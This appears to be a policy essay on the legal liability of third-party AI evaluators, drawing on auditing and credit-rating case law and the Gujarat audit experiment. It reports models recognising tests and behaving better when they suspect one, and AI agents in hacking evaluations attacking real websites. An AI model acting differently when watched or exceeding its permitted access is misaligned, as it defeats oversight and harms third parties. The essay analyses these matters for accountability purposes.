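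An evaluator who allows too few attempts, for example, can miss a dangerous capability. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task 5% of the time, and each attempt is independent. If the evaluator allows 10 attempts, the chance of seeing no success is 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60%. With 100 attempts, it falls to about 0.6%. At the usual 95% confidence level, 10 failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 26%, while 100 rule out rates above about 3%.

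Making only 10 attempts isn't necessarily careless, since each may take hours of computing time and the developer may have allowed only a week. But a competent evaluator shouldn't report 10 failures as proof that the model is incapable. Elementary arithmetic is enough to see that error, even without an agreed standard for AI evaluation.

Official bodies have mostly avoided telling evaluators which methods to use. NIST, the US standards institute, proposed a general standard for testing AI that would not prescribe specific methods, because methods were changing too quickly. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together ten governments and other public authorities, issued a best-practice document for third-party evaluators (NAAIMES (2026)). But UK AISI's summary of the questions still open among evaluation experts included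 what evaluators should prioritise when eliciting a model's abilities and how much of their methods to publish. An evaluator accused of weak elicitation would cite that list in its defence in court.

This defence will get weaker as researchers publish more. Adan and colleagues note that in a 2025 exercise run by government institutes, AI systems that scored other models' answers were least reliable in Kiswahili. An evaluator might reasonably have trusted an automated Kiswahili score before that result, but relying on one will now be much harder to defend unless a Kiswahili speaker checks at least a sample of the answers.

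Hindsight can also make an evaluation seem more careless than it was. Once an attacker has used a model to shut down a hospital, the instructions that made the attack possible will look obvious. A court should ask an expert which methods competent evaluators were using on the date of the report, ideally before the expert learns what the attacker did.

### Models that notice the test

A model with evaluation awareness, the ability to detect tests, may behave differently when it is being tested. In the 2025 paper *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. The best models did much better than chance, though not quite as well as people. Later that year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs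 of this suspicion, it behaved somewhat worse in some experiments.

An evaluator that overlooked this problem in 2023 has a good excuse. By 2026, a competent evaluator should have known about it and looked for signs of it. An evaluator that can read the model's written reasoning, as METR could with GPT-5.6 Sol, can search for remarks about being tested and compare the runs that contain them with the rest.

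Suppose an evaluator runs 200 trials. In 60 of them, the model writes that it suspects a test, and it behaves well every time. In the other 140, it misbehaves 14 times. The misbehaviour rate is 7% overall but 10% when the model shows no suspicion. The second figure may be a better guide to real use, though the trials in which the model suspected a test might also have involved easier situations. An evaluator that noticed the model's remarks and published only the 7% has left out an important limitation, and the omission can be proved from its own records.

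The case is harder if the model never mentions its suspicion. An evaluator that can only send queries may have no way to discover that suspicion, and calling the evaluator careless would amount to making it liable without fault. But the evaluator can still tell readers that the results might not hold outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether results mean much beyond the settings researchers tested. After such public warnings, an evaluator can't reasonably claim that it didn't know about this limitation.

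Evidence from real use would help, because ordinary work gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. One claim Apollo is examining at OpenAI is that models have not attempted subversion (covertly working against their developers' intentions) during internal use. Evaluators can check this only with records from the developer. It would be wrong to demand the same check from an evaluator that asked for those records and didn't get them.

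### When a test escapes into the real world

Jefferson Public Radio reported that in 2026, AI agents that companies were testing for hacking ability attacked real business and government websites. These attacks are the best real examples so far of disputes over whether an AI evaluation was careful enough, though they concern the safety of the tests, not the accuracy of a report.

Irregular's hacking exercise had internet access by mistake, and a model broke into a real website. If OpenAI's account is right, two simple checks might have prevented this. Before the exercise started, somebody could have tried to reach an outside website from the test network and looked up whether the fictional target's name was in use. A claimant could also point to a published standard, since internet engineers have reserved addresses ending in ".test" for testing since 1999.

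Irregular might reply that a realistic exercise needs realistic names, and that the network was supposed to be closed. That is a fair argument for choosing the name, but using a realistic name makes it more important to check that the network is closed. OpenAI, as the client, also has its own reasons to emphasise a contractor's mistake in its account. It may share the fault if it should have checked the setup itself.

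The UK institute gave its agents internet access on purpose, and it has said that missing instructions may have contributed to what they did. A claimant would quote that statement. But a court should be careful not to treat every such finding as an admission of negligence, because an organisation that investigates itself after an accident can always find something it could have done better.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency. The evaluations went back to April. A fault that lasts for months is harder to excuse than a single slip, because a careful tester would check the network traffic after the first few runs. The main questions are therefore when somebody could first have noticed the fault and who was responsible for looking.

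In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. The California Attorney General's lawsuit against OpenAI may eventually lead a court to decide what precautions a developer must take, but the ruling won't necessarily clarify much about outside evaluators.

The investigation of that attack also raised a question of care. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at another nonprofit, spent six days in total at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators disclosed in their report that they had relied on the agents and that the agents had worse judgement than human researchers, so readers could discount the findings accordingly.

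Evaluators will increasingly have more logs than people can read, so it is sensible to use AI to search them. But the person who signs the report should read a random sample of the original logs and compare it with what the AI reported. An evaluator that passes on an AI's summary without checking any of it has done little more than one that never opened its logs.

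## Dividing responsibility when several parties failed

A careless evaluator can usually point to somebody else who also failed. The hospital group NMC Health collapsed in 2020 after hiding billions of dollars of debt, and its administrators sued its auditor, EY, for more than £2 billion. EY replied that NMC's managers had misled it, and also blamed EY Middle East, a separate firm in the same network (City AM's *EY accused of missing 'red flag' in NMC collapse*). In a related case in Abu Dhabi, NMC's founder called himself a victim of the chief executive, who blamed the founder. The court held both liable and found that the founder had helped hide borrowings from EY (Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi court rules BR Shetty, ex-CEO liable* (2026)).

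In *NMC Health v EY*, no English judge divided the blame between EY and the managers, because the administrators settled for £105.5 million after the trial but before the judgment. The litigation funders received about £70 million of that, according to the figures in Bubb Humfryes (2026).

### Who bears the share that nobody can pay

Under joint and several liability, victims can collect their whole loss from any party that legally caused it. The parties needn't have acted together, so a developer and an evaluator that made separate mistakes can each be liable for the whole loss. FindLaw explains that if some defendants are insolvent, the solvent ones pay the full amount. The law firm Kennedys warns that many defendants wrongly believe they can owe only their own percentage.

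A defendant that pays more than its share can recover the excess from the others through a claim for contribution. It can collect only if the others have the money to pay.

Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, and the victims lose whatever an insolvent defendant can't pay.

Comparative fault reduces a claim by the claimant's own share of the blame. If a court holds a hospital 20% responsible for a $5 million loss because it ignored a security update, the hospital can recover at most $4 million.

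Joint and several liability can be harsh on a party that was only slightly at fault. A large accounting firm that was 5% to blame could end up paying a bankrupt developer's share of the damages. But when the developer is the solvent party, the rule seems fair. The developer chose the evaluator and could have asked about its insurance, while the victims had no say in either.

### Caps and indemnities

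A developer and an evaluator can agree on how to split a loss between themselves, but the $400,000 cap in the invented case doesn't bind the victims. If a court held the evaluator responsible for 30% of the $200 million in harm, or $60 million, the victims could still take all $6 million that the evaluator and its insurer have.

If the victims collect all their damages from the developer instead, the developer can claim contribution from the evaluator. Depending on its wording, the cap may limit that claim to $400,000, in which case the evaluator might stay in business.

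The contract between the developer and the evaluator could also include an indemnity. If the evaluator had promised to cover all of the developer's losses, that promise would still be worth only $6 million. If the developer had instead agreed to cover the evaluator's liability to outsiders, the victims could benefit greatly, because the developer's money could pay the evaluator's $60 million share even under several liability. However, the clause might exclude carelessness or reimburse only what the evaluator had already paid.

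### Can a developer sue an evaluator it deceived?

Suppose a developer has two versions of a model. It gives the evaluator the one that refuses to write malware, hides the other, and then releases the hidden version with the evaluator's favourable report. After paying the victims of an attack, it sues the evaluator for not noticing the switch.

A developer that already knew what the evaluator should have warned it about would struggle to prove that the evaluator caused its loss. Lady Hale made this point about auditors in a passage that Spearman (2026) quotes in *The Wine Enterprise Investment Scheme Limited (In Liquidation) v Crowe UK LLP*.

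New York's courts would probably reject the claim for another reason. Under a doctrine called *in pari delicto* ("in equal fault"), a court won't settle a dispute between two wrongdoers. To apply it to a company, the court must decide whose wrongdoing counts as the company's. In *Kirschner v. KPMG LLP* (2010), Judge Read wrote that whatever employees do or learn within the scope of their authority counts as the company's own act or knowledge, even if they are committing fraud.

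The decision covered two lawsuits. In one, the chief executive of Refco, a brokerage, had hidden hundreds of millions of dollars of bad debt, and a trustee acting for Refco's creditors sued its auditors and other advisers. In the other, shareholders suing on behalf of the insurer AIG accused its auditor, PwC, only of carelessly missing a fraud by AIG's senior officers. The court held that New York law would bar even a claim like this unless an exception applied.

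That exception covers only an employee who has "totally abandoned" the company's interests, as an embezzler does. Fraud that helps the company attract customers or investors doesn't qualify, even if the executive who committed it wanted a bonus and the company later goes bankrupt. A developer whose managers hid a dangerous version to win customers would therefore lose. It might have a claim if an employee had hidden test results to cover up their own theft of the model's weights.

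Judge Read argued that a company can control its own managers better than its auditor can. The company's creditors and shareholders may be innocent, but the owners of the accounting firm, who would have to pay them, may be innocent too. According to JD Supra, the dissent replied that the ruling "effectively immunizes auditors" when insiders commit fraud. That overstates the ruling's effect, since Read noted that PwC had paid $97.5 million to settle a separate case brought by AIG's shareholders.

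People injured by the model hid nothing, so the ruling doesn't stop them from suing the developer or the evaluator directly. But if their claims bankrupt the developer, a trustee who sues the evaluator for the creditors' benefit will be in the developer's legal position. The developer's dishonesty could then defeat the trustee's claim, just as Refco's dishonesty defeated the claim brought for its creditors.

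#### Courts that let some of these claims through

New Jersey's highest court had taken a different approach four years earlier. Two officers of Physician Computer Network, which made software for doctors, had invented revenue and deceived its auditor, KPMG. In *NCP Litigation Trust v. KPMG LLP*, Zazzali (2006) allowed a trust representing the shareholders to sue KPMG for negligence. He reasoned that courts attribute an employee's knowledge to a company to protect innocent outsiders, and that KPMG didn't deserve this protection if it had been negligent in the work it was hired to do.

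Under the decision, KPMG could still use the defence against shareholders who took part in the fraud or should have known about it, and it would pay only for its own share of the loss. Its duties depended on what it had agreed to do. One dissenting judge would have required something worse than ordinary carelessness, such as recklessness.

Under Pennsylvania's rule, as Read describes it, an auditor that was merely careless can use the defence if the company was at least as much to blame, but one that colluded with the managers can't. In the original version of the invented case, the evaluator lied and the head of safety testing knew. If they had colluded, the developer might still have a claim in Pennsylvania.

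New Jersey's approach seems better suited to AI because it lets a court reduce a claim instead of rejecting it. It also protects an evaluator with a narrow job, since one hired only to query a model hasn't promised to find a version the developer is hiding.

English courts have moved in a similar direction. In 2009, the House of Lords barred a company from suing its auditors because the fraudster was its only owner and controller, according to Browne Jacobson's *Auditor negligence and causation*. But in *Singularis Holdings Ltd (In Official Liquidation) v Daiwa Capital Markets Europe Ltd* (2019), the UK Supreme Court required a bank to compensate a company for paying out its money on the dishonest orders of the company's sole shareholder. The bank's duty existed to protect the company from this kind of order, so the court refused to treat his fraud as the company's own in that claim. It upheld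 a 25% reduction in the damages.

The wine case shows how little such a claim can be worth. The company's two directors raised about £4.2 million from investors. When they wound the company up in 2020, one of them declared that it had £4,515,339 in the bank, but the liquidators found £6.50. Its auditor, Crowe, had been careless in all seven years it audited the accounts. Yet warning the directors would have been pointless, and the judge saw only a 10% chance that the shareholders would have acted effectively if they had learned that Crowe had withheld its usual clean opinion. According to Solicitors Journal's *Wine Enterprise Investment Scheme v Crowe UK*, he also halved the damages because of the directors' fraud. The company had claimed up to £8.4 million and won about £102,000. It also had to pay most of Crowe's legal costs from the date a £3.175 million settlement offer expired.

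The judge also held that Crowe had no duty to write to the shareholders directly. An AI evaluator could insist in its contract that its report go to the board's safety committee, for example, as well as to the managers. Someone who could stop the release would then receive the warning even if the managers were hiding something.

### When an evaluator should have looked further

An evaluator can fairly blame the developer's lie only if a competent evaluator would have believed it too. It is less clear how convincing the lie must be, and Bubb Humfryes lists this among the questions the NMC judgment might have settled.

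Crowe's admissions give examples of warning signs. The wine company claimed to keep large sums with a Bermudan company called Lilliput, and Crowe didn't find out enough about Lilliput. In 2016 Crowe learned that one of the wine company's directors was also a director of Lilliput. It later accepted that it should have asked why he hadn't said so before, and that it should not have relied on certificates and balance sheets he supplied. Lilliput turned out to have no bank account. In the New Jersey case, the shareholders' trust alleged that checking the company's bank records would have shown that a $3.5 million cheque had never been deposited.

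In both cases the auditor allegedly trusted insiders about something it could have checked elsewhere. An AI evaluator makes the same mistake if it accepts a developer's summary of a test when the original logs are available. It should also ask questions if a test that normally takes nine hours finishes in four minutes, or if the version number in the logs differs from that of the model it was supposed to test.

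If the developer refuses to explain, the evaluator should say so in the report or withdraw. The administrators of NMC Health alleged that EY kept auditing the company despite suspecting that managers were withholding documents (Bloomberg Law, *EY Accused of Negligence at £2 Billion Trial Over NMC Health*, 2025). EY denied being careless. An evaluator that suspects it is being deceived is in a worse position than one that was completely fooled, because it had a reason to check.

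An evaluator isn't careless for failing to spot forged logs if the times, version numbers and results all look right and the evaluator has no independent records to compare them with.

### Dividing the $200 million

In the careless version of the invented case, the evaluator didn't notice that five tests had crashed. Suppose the head of safety testing knew but said nothing, and the executive signed without asking. Suppose also that the only harm is injuries and property damage, every victim wins, and the developer can pay the full $200 million, but the evaluator and its insurer can pay only $6 million.

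The shares below are assumptions, and a real court might choose very different ones. Shares varied widely in the earlier English cases that Spearman reviewed. After Barings bank collapsed because of unauthorised trading by Nick Leeson, a judge cut the claim against its auditors by 50% for the period when only Leeson was at fault, and by 80% once managers had also failed to supervise him. In another case against an auditor, the cut was 25% for some losses and 100% for others.

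Suppose the court assigns 60% to the developer, 30% to the evaluator and 10% to the two individuals. As their employer, the developer also has to pay the individuals' share.

| What happened | Developer / evaluator / individuals | Victims collect under joint and several liability | Victims collect under several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator didn't open the logs | 60% / 30% / 10% | $200 million | $146 million |
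| The developer also hid the missing tests from the evaluator's reviewers | 80% / 10% / 10% | $200 million | $186 million |
| Instead, the executive had been told in writing that the tests were missing | 50% / 20% / 30% | $200 million | $166 million |

In the first row, under several liability, the developer pays $140 million and the evaluator pays $6 million of the $60 million it owes. The victims lose the other $54 million. Under joint and several liability, the developer makes up the difference. It can claim contribution from the evaluator, but even without a cap it can't get back more than $6 million.

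In the second row, the developer's staff gave the evaluator's reviewers logs from an older model that had completed all eight tests. The evaluator keeps a 10% share because nobody noticed that the version number in the logs was wrong. If the staff had changed that number too, the evaluator's share might be zero, and the developer would owe the whole $200 million under either rule.

In the third row, the executive could have stopped the release and knew why it should wait, so the evaluator's mistake matters less. If the executive would have released the model regardless of the report's findings, the evaluator could argue that its report caused none of the harm. The written warning also helps the head of safety testing if they sent it.

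Under several liability, the victims therefore recover more when more of the blame falls on the developer and its staff. A smaller share helps the evaluator much less, because its $6 million is only 3% of the harm, and any share above that could take everything it has.

If the developer could pay only $100 million, the victims would collect $109 million under either rule, including $3 million from the executive.

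Many American states mix the two rules. According to a 2020 chart by the law firm White and Williams, California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and property damage, but only severally liable for non-economic losses, such as pain. If $60 million of the harm were non-economic, the victims in the first row would collect $188 million, provided the evaluator's $6 million went towards the non-economic losses.

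New Hampshire normally lets defendants who are less than 50% at fault pay only their own share. But *Sidestepping the Repeal of Joint and Several Liability a Case Study* explains that the other defendants have to cover whatever an insolvent defendant can't pay.

Under a fixed threshold, a small difference in blame can greatly change what a defendant owes. ATRA's *Joint and Several Liability* describes a 2002 Pennsylvania law, later struck down on procedural grounds, that kept joint and several liability for defendants who were more than 60% liable or had committed intentional fraud. Under that law, the developer would have owed $120 million if its total share were 60% and $200 million if it were 61%.

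### Who knew, and who could have stopped the release

A court can't divide responsibility sensibly without knowing who knew that tests were missing, when they found out, and whether they could have delayed the release.

A 2026 English case shows why the evidence has to cover each person separately. The buyer of a pharmaceutical business accused the seller, Johnson Matthey, of fraud because a promise in the sale contract was false. The High Court agreed that the promise was false but rejected the fraud claim. Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that the buyer couldn't combine what different executives knew to show the company was dishonest. According to Stephenson Harwood's *One dishonest mind*, a single executive had to both know the facts that made the promise false and understand enough about the promise.

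By that reasoning, an AI developer might escape a fraud claim if its head of safety testing knew that five tests were missing but never saw the certificate, and the executive who signed it didn't know they were missing. An email between them, or a record that the head of safety testing had read the draft certificate, could change the result.

Besides a file of what the signatory saw before signing, the developer should therefore keep a dated record for each release of:

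- the exact version of the model in each test, and the version it released;
- who opened each result, and when;
- each warning, who received it and how they replied;
- who had the power to delay the release.

The evaluator needs its own record of what it asked for, what it received and what the developer refused to provide. Before the release, each side could give the other a digital fingerprint of its files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The fingerprints would reveal no trade secrets, but a court could use them years later to check whether either side had changed its records.

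## Does the threat of liability make assessments more truthful?

Supporters of liability predict that evaluators will write fewer false reports if they may have to pay for them. Opponents predict that evaluators will leave the field, test less, or write reports too cautious to be useful. AI evaluation is too new to show who is right, so the evidence has to come from older industries, some of which resemble it more than others.

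### The factory auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports them to the state regulator. Under the original rules, the factory chose and paid the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

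Under the old audit system, factories paid about $480 on average for an audit, but doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost about $800. Some auditors had apparently not taken all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 and 2010, 240 of them stayed under the old rules. The researchers randomly selected the other 233 for new rules, which made four changes:

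- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter of auditors received $700 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the most accurate half $1,050.

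Near the end, the colleges repeated readings at some plants that were still under the old rules. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the limit for particles in chimney gas, but the repeat readings showed that 59% were above it. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules reduced such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

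About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The reduction came mostly from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants also strongly affected the average, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimated reduction to 0.11. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the researchers' own network, reports a 28% reduction in air and water emissions, but the measured change in air pollution alone was too small to distinguish from chance.

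#### What the experiment did not test

Nobody in the experiment faced a new lawsuit or fine, so it did not test liability. The old rules already allowed the regulator to strip an auditor of its certificate for an inaccurate report and to void that auditor's reports on other plants. Auditors lied despite these severe penalties, probably because the regulator rarely examined their reports closely. A penalty might have deterred them if they had expected the regulator to enforce it.

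The researchers also made several changes at once, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. But all of those auditors became eligible for bonuses at the same time, so something else might explain the rise. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay would have achieved much without the repeat checks, since auditors could have kept the money and gone on inventing readings.

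AI evaluation has a similar conflict of interest, because most AI developers also choose their evaluators. The lies resemble the five missing tests in the invented case. Repeating a test should be easier for AI than for pollution, because pollution changes from day to day, while a developer can store the exact version of a model.

Other differences make the Gujarat results harder to apply to AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and a fixed numerical limit for each pollutant. Only a few organisations can test a frontier model for biological risks, and they disagree about methods. An accuracy bonus based on matching results could therefore punish the better evaluator if it finds a dangerous ability that the other misses. A fund could avoid this by basing bonuses only on facts that can be checked against records, such as whether every test ran on the right version of the model.

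The size of the bonus matters too. In Gujarat, the gap between the highest and lowest pay was 39% of the average fee. On the invented evaluator's $400,000 contract, that would be about $156,000, which is less than the $250,000 the evaluator saved by skipping five tests. To be deterred from skipping them, the evaluator would also have to fear losing future work.

### Paying AI evaluators from a common fund

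Gujarat later made part of the experiment permanent. According to J-PAL, factories across the state have paid a fixed price for audits since March 2015, and software has assigned the auditors at random, so neither the factory nor an official can choose a friendly one.

Research on other industries also supports taking the choice of auditor away from the client. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) reviewed this research in *Outsider Oversight* and found that car owners who can choose an emissions tester tend to pick a lenient one. A study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before. The evidence on forcing companies to change auditors regularly is more mixed, because a long-serving auditor may become too friendly with the client but also understands it better.

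*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderately deep audit would cost $1 million or more, so one large company's contribution could pay for several.

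Developers disagree about how evaluators should be hired and funded. In June 2026, Anthropic called for licensed evaluators, pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for a lenient evaluator, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. OpenAI's proposal would let developers hire their own auditors. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification organizations, calls OpenAI's proposal the weakest on this point.

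Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing systems in high-risk industries and recommended funding AI audits with both public money and industry fees. They would have public bodies take part directly in the most sensitive model tests and leave much of the rest to private auditors under public oversight. They did not measure whether any of the nine systems produced accurate audits. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that AI companies should pay for shared testing equipment but not for writing the standards, because funding the standards would give them influence over what counts as safe.

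A common fund on its own would copy only part of the Gujarat experiment. If developers still chose the evaluator, the evaluator would still have a financial reason to be lenient. If nobody repeated the tests, a developer could offer an evaluator a consulting contract or a job in return for a good report. Koivula and Tlaie's plan deals with the first problem. For the second, they suggest eligibility rules, rotation, second reviewers and a protected way to report interference. They don't suggest surprise repeat tests, which the Gujarat results are a good reason to add.

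Under the plan, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, would also bring together the first members and provide the initial funding. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, but developers who disliked its choices could stop contributing. A compulsory fee would prevent this.

### When the rating agencies refused

A 2010 change in American law that affected credit rating agencies provides more direct evidence about liability. These agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and their leniency had contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

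An SEC rule had exempted credit rating agencies from section 11 of the Securities Act, which lets investors sue experts who consent to being cited in a prospectus. The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law passed in response to the 2008 crisis, ended the exemption on 22 July 2010.

Standard & Poor's, Moody's, Fitch and DBRS responded by withdrawing their ratings from public offering documents, as Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market* describes. This immediately caused problems for companies that sold securities backed by loans, because another SEC rule required the prospectus to disclose any rating a sale depended on, and the company couldn't do so without the agency's consent. Ford's finance company had to halt a $1.082 billion offering backed by car loans the day after the president signed the act, according to Morgan Lewis'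 *Dodd-Frank Act's Impact on Rating Agencies* (2010).

The SEC's staff relented the same day, saying they would not recommend action against companies that left ratings out of these documents, at first for six months. In November, the SEC's *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (2010) extended this relief "pending further notice" because the agencies still refused to consent. An industry representative told Asset Securitization Report, in *SEC Extends No-Action Letter on 436(G) Repeal*, that without the extension the whole public market in these securities would have closed in late January.

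One attorney general said the SEC could instead have recognised new agencies that were willing to accept the liability, according to Hamilton (2011). In January 2022, ten organisations and individuals were still asking the SEC to reverse the relief (Americans for Financial Reform, *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit*, 2022).

The episode supports the prediction that some evaluators will refuse liability if they can. But the agencies continued to rate securities and only kept their ratings out of the document that would have exposed them to lawsuits. Because the SEC gave way so quickly, nobody learned whether the agencies would have given in after a month, or whether a competitor would have replaced them.

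AI evaluators could have similar bargaining power. If every competent auditor refused to sign the yearly audits that Illinois will require, the state would have to either relax the rule or punish developers for lacking audits they couldn't buy. One auditor's refusal would matter much less if others were willing to do the work.

Accountants routinely consent to section 11 liability for the accounts they audit, so refusal isn't inevitable. They can defend their work by pointing to detailed professional standards, and they mostly report on the past. A credit rating is a prediction, and a conclusion that a model won't help criminals is partly a prediction too. An AI evaluator might reasonably accept liability for stating that it ran 200 tests, but refuse it for predicting how the model will be used.

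### Lower ratings and weaker warnings

Dodd-Frank also increased the agencies' liability for inaccurate ratings more generally, and made it easier for the SEC to bring claims against them. Dimitrov, Tang and Palia (2014), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, compared corporate bond ratings from before the act with those from July 2010 to May 2012. If liability had made the agencies more careful, their ratings should have become more accurate. Instead, the ratings became more pessimistic and less useful to investors:

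| Measure | Change after Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|
| Odds that a bond had a rating below investment grade (a risky bond) | 1.19 times higher |
| Odds of a "false warning", meaning a risky rating for a bond that didn't default within a year | 1.84 times higher |
| Average fall in a bond's price after a downgrade | From 1.023% to 0.654% |
| Average fall in the company's share price after a downgrade | From 2.461% to 1.248% |

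Dimitrov and colleagues think the agencies were protecting themselves, because a rating that was too high was much more likely to bring a lawsuit than one that was too low. Investors understood this and paid less attention to downgrades. The effects were larger in industries where Fitch had a small market share, which fits this explanation because earlier research suggested that Moody's and Standard & Poor's cared more about their reputations in those industries.

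The study has two weaknesses as a test of liability. It compares different years, and markets changed in many ways after the financial crisis, though the researchers tried to allow for other influences. Their measure of a false warning is crude, because most risky bonds don't default in any given year, so a low rating can be reasonable even if the borrower pays. The weaker price reactions are better evidence that the ratings had become less informative.

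A second paper, *The Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on the Informational Content of Credit Ratings*, found that companies became less likely to seek a rating from Fitch after the act, and that Fitch's ratings had less effect on borrowing costs. Greater liability may have weakened Fitch, the smaller competitor, although the fall in demand could have had another cause.

Like AI evaluators, rating agencies are few in number, are usually chosen by their clients, and make uncertain judgements that outsiders rely on. Some extra pessimism might be welcome in AI assessments, since missing a model's ability to help make a biological weapon could be much worse than delaying a safe model. But if evaluators protected themselves by calling every model potentially dangerous, developers could not tell from their assessments which models needed stronger safeguards.

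AI evaluators also face pressure to sound reassuring, because a developer can stop inviting an evaluator whose warnings it dislikes. Liability for false reassurance might partly offset that pressure instead of making reports too pessimistic. The ratings study can't show which effect would be stronger.

### The end of Arthur Andersen

Severe punishment can also reduce competition. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron and also sold it consulting services. Raji and colleagues write that Andersen's fear of losing this lucrative client is widely thought to have contributed to accounts that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion.

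In 2002, a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice over the destruction of Enron documents, and the firm stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen's clients and most of its staff had left. After Andersen's collapse, large companies had only four major accounting firms to choose from.

This was a criminal case about documents, not a negligence claim over a careless audit, so it is weak evidence of how ordinary liability affects accuracy. It does show that a sanction that drives clients away is hard to reverse. Losing a firm this way could be even worse in a field as small as AI evaluation. To avoid this, a regulator could fine a large evaluator, remove the people responsible, or ban it from one type of work, and close only firms that are dishonest throughout.

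Andersen also had a great deal to lose before it failed. The risk of a large loss, like the fear of losing a licence, does not reliably outweigh pressure from an important client, particularly if the people earning the fees expect nobody to catch them.

### Careful or merely cautious

Both sides expect evaluators to avoid legal costs, but they disagree about how. Liability will make reports more accurate if better testing is the cheapest way to avoid being sued, but many evaluators will turn down the work or add a disclaimer if that is cheaper.

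The effect of liability probably depends on the type of mistake. Checking the logs to confirm that five tests ran takes little effort, and an evaluator can be almost certain of getting it right. The threat of paying for such a mistake should therefore make evaluators more careful, at least if someone is likely to discover it and the evaluator or its insurer has enough money at stake. But searching a model for every dangerous ability takes a lot of work and is never finished, so even a good evaluator may promise less if it is liable for every one it misses.

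Evaluators' behaviour in 2025 and 2026 doesn't show whether the threat of liability makes assessments more truthful, because they were already cautious without much threat of it. METR, for example, drew a narrow conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol and included warnings with it. If the same warnings had appeared after a new liability law, a reader might have wrongly attributed them to the law. Caseware's decision to write "evaluation report" instead of "assurance" is a clearer example of a company adjusting its words to legal rules, but it may not have changed the quality of the tests.

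Evaluators were not visibly rushing to leave the field by late 2026 either. Four signed agreements with OpenAI in November, two months after California's governor signed the new laws on AI auditors. But those laws mostly left liability for a careless report to the general law, so the agreements are weak evidence about whether liability drives evaluators away. A commentary in Fortune (2026) predicts that the proposed FRONTIER Act would attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers to independent verification. It also notes that AI companies still employ most of the experts, so new evaluators would have to hire people away from the developers they test.

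The developers' proposals reveal little about their views on evaluators' liability. Fathom's comparison of the June 2026 plans covers who should license evaluators, who should pay them and who should be able to stop a release, but not whether an injured person should be able to sue an evaluator over a careless report.

The evidence for inspecting evaluators is better than the evidence for suing them. Besides the Gujarat experiment, Raji and colleagues cite a study of firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Firms that the American audit regulator could inspect produced better audits than those, mostly abroad, that it was not allowed to inspect. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result fits what happened in Gujarat.

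### Evidence that would decide it

Repeating the tests behind a random sample of reports would provide the most useful evidence. A second team would test the stored version of each model without knowing the first team's result. If false reassurances became rarer after a change in liability, but not where the law stayed the same, that would support the case for liability. The second team should also count false warnings, because an evaluator can avoid false reassurance by calling every model dangerous.

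Such a study would need about 40 independent repeats before the change and 40 after it if the rate of false reassurance fell from 29% to 5%, about as much as in Gujarat. If the rate fell only to 20%, it would need about 350 in each period. These numbers would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The few companies at the frontier may not produce that many reports for years, though each report contains several tests that a second team could repeat.

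The wording of reports would help show whether evaluators had become more careful or were only hedging. Researchers could record how many dangers each report covers, how firm its conclusions are, and whether its warnings change with the results. If reports on a harmless model and a dangerous one carried the same disclaimers, readers would have reason to ignore them, like the investors who stopped reacting to downgrades. Researchers could also check whether developers add safeguards or delay releases after a bad report.

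Illinois's compulsory audits begin in 2028 and should show how many auditors are willing to sign. Researchers would need to know which firms entered and left, not just how many, since the departure of a careless firm is good news. They would also need to know what the remaining firms charged and whether they narrowed their work. Researchers should be able to learn more from the contracts. If auditors sign only when the developer promises to pay any claims against them, the law will have moved the cost to the developer without giving auditors much reason to test better.

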